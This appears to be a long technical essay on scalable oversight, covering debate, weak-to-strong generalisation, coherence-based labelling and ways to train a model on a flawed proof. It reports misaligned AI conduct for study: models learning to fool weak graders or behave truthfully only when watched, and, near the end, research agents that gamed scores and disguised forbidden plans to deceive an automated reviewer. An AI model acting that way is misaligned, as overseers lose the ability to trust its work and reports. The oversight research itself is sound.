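An accuracy of 57.6% is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and with about 100 people in each condition, the difference may be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable. Its questions were also simple factual ones with two options, and no outside expert had checked the answers.

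The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that change could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably already knew many of the facts, which left little for debate to add.

Panels of AI judges did no better with seven members than with three. On panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Seven-member panels that mixed different models did benefit from discussion.

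### A growing gap between overseer and model

Tests with today's models cannot show whether a method will work on much stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using four games in which a weaker overseer faces a stronger model. It measured the gap between them in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

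In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Good oversight should do better than that, because the rules of a debate favour the side telling the truth. But oversight still succeeds less often as the model gets stronger relative to its overseer, so a model's successor will probably have a higher false approval rate than the one measured on the model itself.

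Developers might keep each gap small by having a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The risk of failure grows with each step. If each step independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance that five steps all succeed would be 59%. A shorter chain has fewer steps that can fail, but each step must bridge a wider gap.

### Checks before trusting the labels

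The developer can test a scheme on the settled theorems from the audit. One group of students would judge the model's proofs unaided, another after reading the model's defence of each proof, and a third with a critic. Comparing their verdicts with the specialists' grades would give t and f for each group. The test needs more than the original 200 proofs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in f from 0.55 to 0.45, the developer needs about 390 wrong proofs in each group, or roughly 560 proofs in all if 70% are wrong.

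Before paying for that, the developer should get the critic's own verdicts on a smaller sample. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the critic won't help the students unless it can tell correct proofs from wrong ones better than they can.

The developer also needs to know whether the students check what the critic writes. The developer can test this by attaching false objections, written in the confident style that trained critics adopt, to some correct proofs. Students who work through the disputed step should reject most of these objections, while students who trust the critic will reject the proofs.

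The developer should test separately for obfuscation by including wrong proofs whose flaw the critic fails to find and measuring how often the students approve them after the debate. An honest critic loses in these cases, so the rules should let it say that it believes a proof is wrong but can't find the error.

When the developer repeats the audit during training, a rise in f suggests that the writer is learning to fool the students, and a fall in t suggests that the critic is learning to fool them. Combining f and t into one accuracy figure could hide either problem.

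No specialist can say which side should have won a debate on the open conjecture, so the students should approve or reject a proof only if the debate reached a step they could check themselves. If it ended in competing claims about lemmas that nobody in the room could settle, they should answer "undecided", as with referred cases.

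## Use labels from easier tasks or from the model's own consistency

If a debate about the open conjecture ends in claims that nobody involved can settle, the developer could stop asking anyone to judge the hard case. One option is to train the model on tasks people can grade and rely on the same behaviour carrying over to tasks they can't. Another is to use no evaluator and train on the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model.

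### Easy tasks and weak supervisors

Easy-to-hard generalisation uses correct labels on easier tasks. Specialists grade proofs of theorems well within their ability, and the model trains on those grades. The developer hopes the model will apply the same standard to harder proofs. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses flawed labels on the hard tasks themselves. The students label the model's hard proofs, and the developer hopes the model learns what they were trying to judge and ignores their mistakes.

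Both methods assume that the model already knows much of what the developer wants from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether that code follows the user's instructions. If so, the labels only have to bring out knowledge the model already has.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had no superhuman model to test this on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The experiment had three steps.

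1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor).

In one test on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that was right 56.6% of the time. A newer model reached 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones, so it recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, a PGR of only 42%. A more accurate student can therefore leave more of its ability unused. The research group EleutherAI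 points out that a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

The students in our example label 57% of the proofs correctly. If a model trained on their labels judged 70% of proofs correctly, and one trained on the specialists' grades judged 90% correctly, the PGR would be 13/33, or 39%. The developer can calculate the PGR only for settled theorems, because finding the ceiling requires correct labels.

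### How much the student recovered

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues tried, but how much better varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when trained by the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the two models were close in size and almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% and rarely more than 20%. That task is the closest of the three to grading proofs, since its purpose is to produce an evaluator for later training.

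An extra term in the loss raised the 25% on language tasks to nearly 80%. It rewards the student for trusting its own verdict:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own verdict),

where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from a target, and α rises to as much as 0.75 during training. To get the student's own verdict, the method rounds its probability to yes or no with a cut-off that makes half of each batch a yes. This works because about half of the examples in these tasks were a yes. The developer wouldn't know where to put the cut-off. Only 30% of the model's proofs are correct, but the students' labels suggest 64%.

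### When the supervisor's errors are easy to imitate

A student can do better than its supervisor only if it fails to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. In these experiments, larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones, although all were trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates complementary knowledge as a possible explanation. A model that is right 60% of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and reach 75% if each knows things the other doesn't.

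Burns and colleagues suspected that their students' task was also unusually easy, because large models can't predict small models' errors well. They tested this by changing the kind of errors while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. When they flipped labels at random, the student did much better than its supervisor. When they built the supervisor from a subset of the student's internal features, so that the student could reproduce its labels exactly, the student improved very little on the supervisor.

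In the most extreme version, every prompt included the supervisor's verdict. The student recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The extra loss term raised these figures to about 5% and 80%.

A model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people find convincing, so it can probably predict the students' verdicts more easily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiment and the real problem and warn that it may have inflated their results.

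When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping at the best point would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels.

### From easy chess puzzles to hard ones

Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them, so Burns and colleagues could also test easy-to-hard generalisation directly. They trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with ratings below cut-offs between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. The models improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500 and sometimes higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse.

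The results on language tasks were more encouraging. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full set, although adding harder examples generally helped. When GPT-4 rated the difficulty, training on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples generalized very well. But these ratings were noisy, so some of the "easy" examples may have been hard.

If training generalizes for proofs as it does for chess puzzles, training on textbook theorems would improve the model's work on slightly harder theorems but help little with an open conjecture. The developer can check how quickly the benefit fades by grading the model's proofs of theorems at several levels of difficulty, but the conjecture will be harder than all of them.

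### Choosing which weak labels to trust

Researchers still use this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps and the same measure. Some work now focuses on filtering the labels. Burns and colleagues had earlier tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. In this case, 57% of the students' labels are correct, so filtering might help if the students are more confident when they are right.

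In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) filter labels on individual reasoning steps, which is closer to what a proof needs. Their models predict how switching off one gene affects another, and experts can't check the reasoning behind hundreds of thousands of predictions, so several automatic judges label each step. The method then checks whether the judges agree on that step and whether they tend to agree on the 20 most similar steps, which sorts the steps into four groups. The training set includes steps from all four groups, because steps on which all the judges agree are often too easy for a model to learn much from. Chan and colleagues report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps.

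The judges knew the correct final answer when they labelled the steps, and nobody can give them that answer for the open conjecture. And if every judge finds lemma 14 and similar lemmas plausible, the method will put lemma 14 in its most trusted group.

### Searching for coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with supervisors altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives every example in a dataset a label such as "true" or "false" and looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

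U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, P is the probability the model assigns to the label yᵢ given all the other examples and their labels. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model can recognise. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked as true, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

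With thousands of examples, nobody could try every combination of labels, so ICM builds the set gradually.

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label. It favours unlabelled examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. It gives that example the label that the model finds likeliest in view of all the others.
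4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries each consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair with the higher score.
5. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step keeps the search from getting stuck on its early guesses. At the start, the search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2, but after 1,000 steps the chance is only about 21%. The search takes two to four steps per example on average. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt.

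The method relies mostly on mutual predictability, but giving every example the same label trivially satisfies it. Ruling out contradictions prevents this. When Wen and colleagues removed that part of the score, the search nearly always gave every example the same label on one of their three main datasets and did only moderately worse on another. Starting from eight wrong labels also made the results only moderately worse.

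### How ICM compared with human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text. The models had to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), recognise true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and tell which of two blog posts a man had written.

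| Task | Fine-tuned on correct or human labels | Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Better reply | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The last task, guessing an author's gender, matters most for a developer whose evaluators are weaker than the model. People guessed correctly only 60% of the time, so their labels would have limited the model's accuracy, while ICM brought out an ability that the human judges didn't have.

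The team also trained a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of replies that ICM had labelled, then used that reward model to train an assistant. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure approval rather than correctness.

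A direct test of the reward models was less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 examples each, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. On two difficult test sets, the model trained on human labels was right 66% of the time, while most of the others did little better than guessing. ICM was ahead when people had labelled only 512 examples. For proofs, specialists can reliably label some theorems, so a few thousand of their grades may be more useful than any number of labels from the model.

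ICM also fails if the model has no ready concept for what the developer wants. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, using an arbitrary rule that the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess the rule, and ICM did no better than chance.

The flawed proof raises a different problem because the model has the concept of a correct proof but applies it wrongly. Suppose ten of its proofs rely on the same false lemma, which it rates as plausible. If all ten are labeled "correct", the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other nine, for a total of 10 × log 0.9 = −1.1. If all ten are labeled "wrong", it might give each label a probability of 0.6, for a total of −5.1. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the search would choose the false "correct" labels because their total is higher. Training on them would make the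 model more likely to accept the lemma.

One of the team's own checks supports this. They made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and the model did worse with them. They suspect that ICM's labels work better because those labels fit how the model already understands the task. That fit helps when the model understands the task well, but on the open conjecture it means that the remaining errors in the labels are probably ones the model would make anyway.

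### A stress test of methods without labels

Benchmarks such as GSM8K have convenient properties that real problems may lack. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without three of these properties and tested a range of methods on them, using the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models.

In the most important prompt-based method, the model labels a set of examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt, labels the examples again, and repeats. Canavan and colleagues used this method instead of ICM because earlier work had found it about as accurate while using much less compute.

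Other methods use a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a truth score from the model's internal values as it processes a statement. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in 2022, trains a probe without labels to give confident and opposite scores to a claim marked true and the same claim marked false. For easy-to-hard generalisation, researchers trained a probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

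#### Features that stand out more than truth

The first datasets contained a feature that a method might learn instead of correctness. In one, the model had to choose the better of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which was random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2, perhaps because these features stand out less to the model.

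Stating the question clearly did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked whether political claims were factually correct, most methods gave labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exception was a group of methods that combined many probes. These failed on another dataset, where most methods detected toxic comments even when the prompt asked about sexually explicit ones.

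A reader's expectation could affect how the flawed proof is labeled in the same way as the professor's answer. If the prompt reveals that a famous mathematician believes the conjecture, labels that follow her opinion will be perfectly coherent.

#### Training sets with mostly one kind of example

CCS assumes roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, but a developer without labels can't know the proportions. Probes trained with CCS did much worse when the training set contained only correct solutions to mathematics problems. They did as well as usual or better when it contained only incorrect solutions, which Canavan and colleagues had not expected.

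A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. The researchers measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 because its training data had nothing to do with the commands. The same probe scored 0.67 on the smaller model.

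The 1,000 proofs in our example are less lopsided, with 300 correct. But if the model makes 1,000 attempts at the open conjecture, all of them may be wrong.

#### Questions without a factual answer

The third dataset mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in the middle to opinions. The researchers measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics:

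relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics)/Var(both together).

This measure is 50% if the method treats the two kinds of question alike. It would be 83% if the scores for opinions had the same average as those for mathematics but a fifth of the variance. Every method scored below 60%, including some that were good at recognising correct mathematics.

The March blog version of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) explains that some methods failed because they had learned to tell mathematics from politics. The method that repeatedly relabels its own examples ended up marking all the politically liberal opinions as correct. A developer therefore can't count on these methods to show where the model should abstain, though the model's token probabilities can partly do so for short factual answers.

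#### Attempts to repair the methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined many probes in the hope that at least one would track truth. The second trained probes on easy labels and consistency together, so that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. Both sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all three challenges.

The test didn't include ICM itself, fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and they were much weaker than current ones. But the test also gave probes trained without labels an advantage they wouldn't have in practice. Such a probe can separate true claims from false ones without revealing which group is which. The researchers used correct labels to settle this, whereas a developer working on an open problem would have to guess.

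### Failures that nobody notices

When a method without labels fails, its output looks much the same as when it succeeds. Labels that follow the professor's opinion are as consistent as labels that follow the mathematics, and a model trained on them will be as confident. Testing on GSM8K wouldn't reveal the problem, because its questions don't include a professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures. They give the example of using such a method to catch AIs that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where nobody would learn that the method was inadequate until something went badly wrong.

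With debate, the developer can watch for a rise in f by auditing the judges. ICM has no judge to audit, and a high U shows only that the labels are consistent with each other. Adding more unlabelled proofs would produce more labels that share the model's mistakes and are therefore consistent with each other.

The developer can get some warning of failure by testing the method on settled theorems as similar as possible to the open conjecture, including a batch in which every proof is wrong. If the method still marks a third of those proofs as correct, it can't be trusted on a conjecture that the model may be unable to prove.

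### Will a model that is truthful on easy tasks stay truthful?

*Training AI to do alignment research*, an optimistic blog post on delegating safety research to AI, proposes rewarding agents for how they reach conclusions, for example how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. Graders would work on questions about which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They would only need to recognise good research habits, without knowing the right answer in advance. The agents could then apply those habits to questions that no grader could answer.

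The author argues that if an agent's skills don't carry over to tasks much harder than its training tasks, it can't do the research, but it isn't yet very dangerous either. If they do carry over, the author still has to show that its honesty does too. The author thinks it will, as long as the agent starts out reasonably honest and stays that way as its work becomes more complex. Agents might also watch one another for signs of trouble. The author judges the agents against human researchers, who are sometimes biased too.

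The difficulty is that a human simulator, which says what its graders would believe, gives the same answers on easy tasks as a truthful model. Both predict a given label equally well, so in terms of evidence,

odds after training data = odds before × 1 × 1 × 1 × …

Adding ten thousand easy theorems would not change the odds. The blog post's author partly concedes this and thinks it plausible that AI will be highly sycophantic by default, since an agent trained to make its reasoning look sound to people can do so without being right.

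A commenter on the post objects that any agent trained to look honest will look honest, so we learn little from its appearance. The commenter also thinks that considering only sincere and scheming agents leaves out most possibilities, including agents whose goals are unsettled or depend on their surroundings. Another reader points out that the worry about AI research is subtle errors that make bad work hard to tell from good. Easy tasks don't train a grader to penalise those errors.

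The experiments give some support to each side. After fine-tuning on ICM's labels, the model was right 90.9% of the time about common misconceptions and was far better than people at guessing authors' gender. In both cases, its most coherent labels seem to have followed the truth more than popular opinion. However, the models may have been trained on discussions of those misconceptions. In the stress test, a professor's remark led most methods away from the truth, even on school mathematics.

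### Observations that would separate truth from approval

Only cases in which approval and truth differ can help us tell which of the two a model has learned to predict. The audit of 200 proofs contains 86 such cases: 77 wrong proofs that the students approved and 9 correct ones that they rejected. If a model trained on the students' labels agrees with the specialists on most of the 86, it has learned something better than the students' opinion, whereas if it agrees with the students, it has learned to predict them. Burns and colleagues similarly measured how often a student model agreed with its supervisor on examples that the supervisor got wrong.

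The 86 cases can't show whether the model has learned the truth or the specialists' opinion. Testing that would require proofs that specialists accepted and later found to be false. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, but every large model has been trained on text about it. The developer would need errors discovered after the model's training data ended, and there are few of those.

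The professor's remark suggests a test that the developer can repeat as often as necessary. The developer shows the model each settled theorem twice, once with a note that an expert believes the proof and once with a note that the expert doubts it. A truthful model gives the same verdict both times. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when the expert is right and 50% when the expert is wrong. The developer can tell from the 40-point difference, but not from the 70% average, that the expert's opinion sways the model's verdict.

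The blog post suggests withholding everything written after 2020 from agents and checking whether they can make superhuman forecasts or rediscover a field's main results. Human approval doesn't affect whether a forecast comes true. The most useful discoveries for this test are ones that experts in 2020 would have rejected, because an agent trying to please them would have avoided those conclusions.

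A model could pass all of these tests and still be truthful only when it expects somebody to find out the answer. One commenter notes that to prevent this, the developer would have to hide from the model whether it is doing original research or work that people know how to grade, and that withholding that much knowledge might make it useless as a researcher. The developer could present recently settled theorems as open problems, but a model with a good knowledge of the field will still recognise a famous conjecture as unsolved.

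## Choose a target, apply it and test what it taught

The developer now has several possible targets for the flawed proof and a rough idea of how much to trust each source of labels. The best target depends mainly on how much harm a wrong proof does and how often the model is right.

### One choice on 1,000 tasks

Suppose the model has attempted 1,000 problems like the conjecture and the invented numbers from before still apply (p = 0.3, t = 0.85, f = 0.55), so 300 of its proofs are correct. The developer will fine-tune the model on the proofs that pass the chosen procedure. Each correct proof in that set counts as 1 and each wrong one as −L, where L is again how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

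Judging alone, the students approve 640 proofs, 385 of them wrong. A critic that lowers f by 9 percentage points, about as much as critics did in the experiments where they helped, reduces this to 577 approved proofs, 322 of them wrong. If the target is always to abstain, the developer endorses no wrong proofs but gives up all 300 correct ones.

Referral and checkable answers need extra assumptions. For referral, suppose specialists have time to review 200 proofs, and the model sends them 200, half of which are correct. They approve 95% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones, each review subtracts 0.1 from the total value, and the model abstains on the other 800 problems. For checkable answers, suppose the model proves a special case in Lean for 600 of the problems, and each special case is worth a tenth of a full proof. The calculation ignores the students' time and the critic's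 computing time.

| Choice | Correct outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Score | L = 0.2 | L = 1 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 255 | 385 | 255 − 385L | 178 | −130 | −1,670 |
| Students with a critic | 255 | 322 | 255 − 322L | 191 | −67 | −1,355 |
| Referral | 95 | 10 | 75 − 10L | 73 | 65 | 25 |
| Checkable answers | 600 special cases | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
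| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving all 1,000 out of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When errors do little harm, as when a mathematician only wants ideas, the students' labels with a critic work best. Referral does better than those labels above L = 0.58, and checkable answers do better than referral above L = 1.5. Above L = 7.5, even the specialists accept enough wrong proofs to make referral worse than abstention. Adding the critic always improves the students' labels, but at L = 1 they still aren't worth using.

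The uncertainty about f matters less here than the value of a special case. The students' unaided labels score below zero once L exceeds 0.78 if f is at the low end of its likely range (0.47), and once L exceeds 0.58 if f is at the high end (0.63). A developer who thinks a wrong proof does as much harm as a correct one does good can therefore reject these labels without measuring f more precisely. But if a special case were worth a quarter of a full proof instead of a tenth, checkable answers would score 150 and beat referral at every L.

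The ranking also changes with p. The next table keeps L at 1. It assumes that 10%, 50% and 95% of the proofs the model refers are correct at the three values of p, and that the model proves 20%, 60% and 95% of the special cases.

| Choice | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | −480 | −130 | 710 |
| Students with a critic | −395 | −67 | 719 |
| Referral | −19 | 65 | 160 |
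| Checkable answers | 20 | 60 | 95 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.9, the students' labels are by far the best choice, because the model writes few wrong proofs for them to approve. At p = 0.05, the specialists aren't worth asking, because their reviews cost 20 and they approve 18 wrong proofs along with 19 correct ones. The students' labels break even at p = 0.39, or at 0.35 with a critic. An open conjecture is probably closest to the first column.

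The score treats every approved proof as an example to copy, so it suits supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, random errors partly cancel out, but errors that follow a pattern do more damage than you would expect from their number. A calculation like this is therefore better for ruling out a target than for proving one safe.

### Leaving the example out of training

In the first table, leaving the examples out scores the same as abstention, but the resulting models are very different. A model trained on 1,000 abstentions may stop looking for proofs, while one trained on none of the examples keeps writing 300 correct proofs and 700 wrong ones per 1,000, and people have to deal with the wrong ones another way. Leaving an example out makes sense when the available labels would do more harm than good, or when nobody can tell whether the model should have abstained.

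Discarding a failure also differs from penalising it. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a theorem, the students approve two, and somebody then finds a mistake in one of those two. If the developer does nothing, the flawed proof's reward of 1 is 0.75 above the group's average, and training reinforces the proof. If the developer discards it, training neither reinforces nor discourages it directly. If the developer changes its reward to zero, that reward is 0.125 below the new average. Discarding the proof therefore provides most of the benefit of penalising it, because both remove the undeserved reward.

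*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is a blog post about which signs of misbehaviour developers should use in training. It lists about ten responses to a detected failure and suggests that many are better than a plain penalty. The developer could discard the example if a separate classifier flags it or if the model admits the fault when asked. The developer could also fix the task that rewarded the misbehaviour. Or an AI judge could describe the fault in general terms, and the developer could train the model on a principle based on that description. For lemma 14, the principle might be to check that an argument covers every case the lemma claims.

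An example kept out of training can still serve as a test. The developer can later ask the corrected model whether lemma 14 holds. A model trained on the counterexample might answer correctly just from memory.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and penalties

If the developer does train on the failure, the most direct method is to demonstrate a better output. A person could write it, or the model could produce it using a method the blog post describes. The developer shows the model the evaluator's findings and asks how it could have served the user better. A copy of the model reads this reflection and writes a new answer. The developer then trains the original model on that answer without showing it the reflection. A copy that has seen the counterexample to lemma 14 might claim the theorem only for odd n. Somebody would still have to check that the argument for odd n is sound.

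A comparison teaches the model which of two outputs is better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer supplies a preferred output y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and training lowers

loss = −log σ(β[Δ(y₊) − Δ(y₋)]),

where Δ(y) is the change in the log-probability of y since training began, β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For the flawed proof, y₊ could be an honest abstention and y₋ the proof.

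The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. With β = 0.1, it falls from 0.69 to 0.13 if the abstention's log-probability rises by 5 and the proof's falls by 15. It falls by the same amount if the abstention's log-probability falls by 10 and the proof's falls by 30. In the second case, the model has become less likely to write either, and the probability has gone to outputs that nobody compared. The developer therefore has to look at what the trained model writes.

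Penalising the proof without naming a better output gives even less control over what replaces it. Suppose the model relies on lemma 14 in 20% of its attempts at the conjecture, writes some other flawed proof in 78% and abstains in 2%. If a penalty eliminates the proofs that rely on lemma 14 and the other outputs become proportionally more frequent, the model will write another flawed proof 97.5% of the time and abstain 2.5% of the time. A penalty works better when the model already produces a good alternative fairly often.

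Whichever method the developer uses, the training data should include tasks that the model can solve, to keep it from abstaining too much. The audit of 200 proofs found 77 wrong proofs that the students had approved. If all 77 become examples of abstention and make up a quarter of the data, the developer also needs 231 solved tasks. The audit supplied only 60 correct proofs, so at least 171 more must come from elsewhere. The solved tasks should resemble the abstention examples in subject, length and wording, or the model could learn to abstain on anything that looks like a research problem.

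### Combining targets

The developer can combine several targets for the flawed proof. The answer could contain a Lean proof for odd n, a 10% probability that the argument for even n can be repaired, and a request for a specialist to examine lemma 14. It makes sense for the model to work in that order, first proving what a program can check, then stating its confidence in the rest, and finally referring whatever an overseer has a realistic chance of settling. That is why it should refer lemma 14, for which a specialist can search for counterexamples, rather than the whole conjecture.

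Each part needs its own label. Lean grades the first part, and specialists grade the third by checking whether the lemma holds. Nobody can score the stated confidence until someone repairs the argument or shows that it can't be repaired, so the developer has to train confidence reporting on settled theorems and give it no reward here.

Adding the rewards would let success in one part make up for failure in another. Suppose a successful Lean proof earns 1 and the students' approval of the remaining prose also earns 1. If the model has a 30% chance of finding the proof and a 64% chance of getting the students' approval, and has time for only one, it earns a higher expected reward by working on the prose. The developer can avoid this by applying each reward only to the tokens of its own part, and by not rewarding the students' approval at all.

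### Automated repair of measurable faults

Developers can also have AI agents search for the best way to apply a correction, if they can measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten such faults. The faults included sycophancy, making claims that a source doesn't support, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

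For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, receive a score and try again. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model or training on benchmark data. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

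The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

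For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

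A developer working by hand can learn some things from the agents' methods. About three quarters of the methods used training data written by the model being repaired. For concealed uncertainty, the fault most like the one in the flawed proof, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to training on comparisons once that scored better. Larger training sets did not raise scores, so changing how the model trains on flawed proofs may help more than collecting more of them.

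Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet could only create training data, and the researchers rejected any solution that made Opus refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being tested. After training on about 2,400 examples, Opus scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The audit covers only those ten faults, so the result doesn't mean 2,400 examples can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training.

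The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the automated reviewer. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

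Such agents could probably find a good way to teach the model to express doubt, because benchmarks can measure that, but they couldn't teach it to judge lemmas like lemma 14 on open problems, where no benchmark contains the answers. Chen and colleagues limit their claims in the same way, citing Bowkis and colleagues on hard-to-supervise research.

### Tests after training

A higher approval rate after a correction is weak evidence of what the model learned. The first test below is the easiest way to check whether the model improved at all, and the last checks whether it learned to please its graders.

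#### Planted tasks

The developer mixes settled theorems, and false statements that resemble theorems, into the model's problems. The old and new versions of the model, from before and after the correction, both attempt these planted tasks. Comparing the versions on the same tasks usually takes fewer tasks than testing each on a separate sample. Suppose that out of 200 planted tasks, the new version does better on 40, worse on 15 and the same on 145. If the correction had no effect, each of the 55 changes would be equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √55, or about 7.4. The observed difference is 25, which is very unlikely to be chance.

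#### An evaluator kept out of training

Because the planted tasks can't include an open problem and the students can't reliably judge one, the developer needs a stronger evaluator whose verdicts never influence the training, such as a panel of specialists who have a week to check each proof.

An evaluator can lose its independence when the developer uses it to choose between versions, even if it never supplies a reward. Suppose the developer tries 150 equally good corrections and has the panel grade 200 proofs from each. By luck alone, the highest-scoring one will look about 9 percentage points more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then testing the winner with Petri, an automated audit in which an AI tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. Petri's results played no part in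 the selection. The developer here could do the same by having a second panel grade new proofs from the winning version only.

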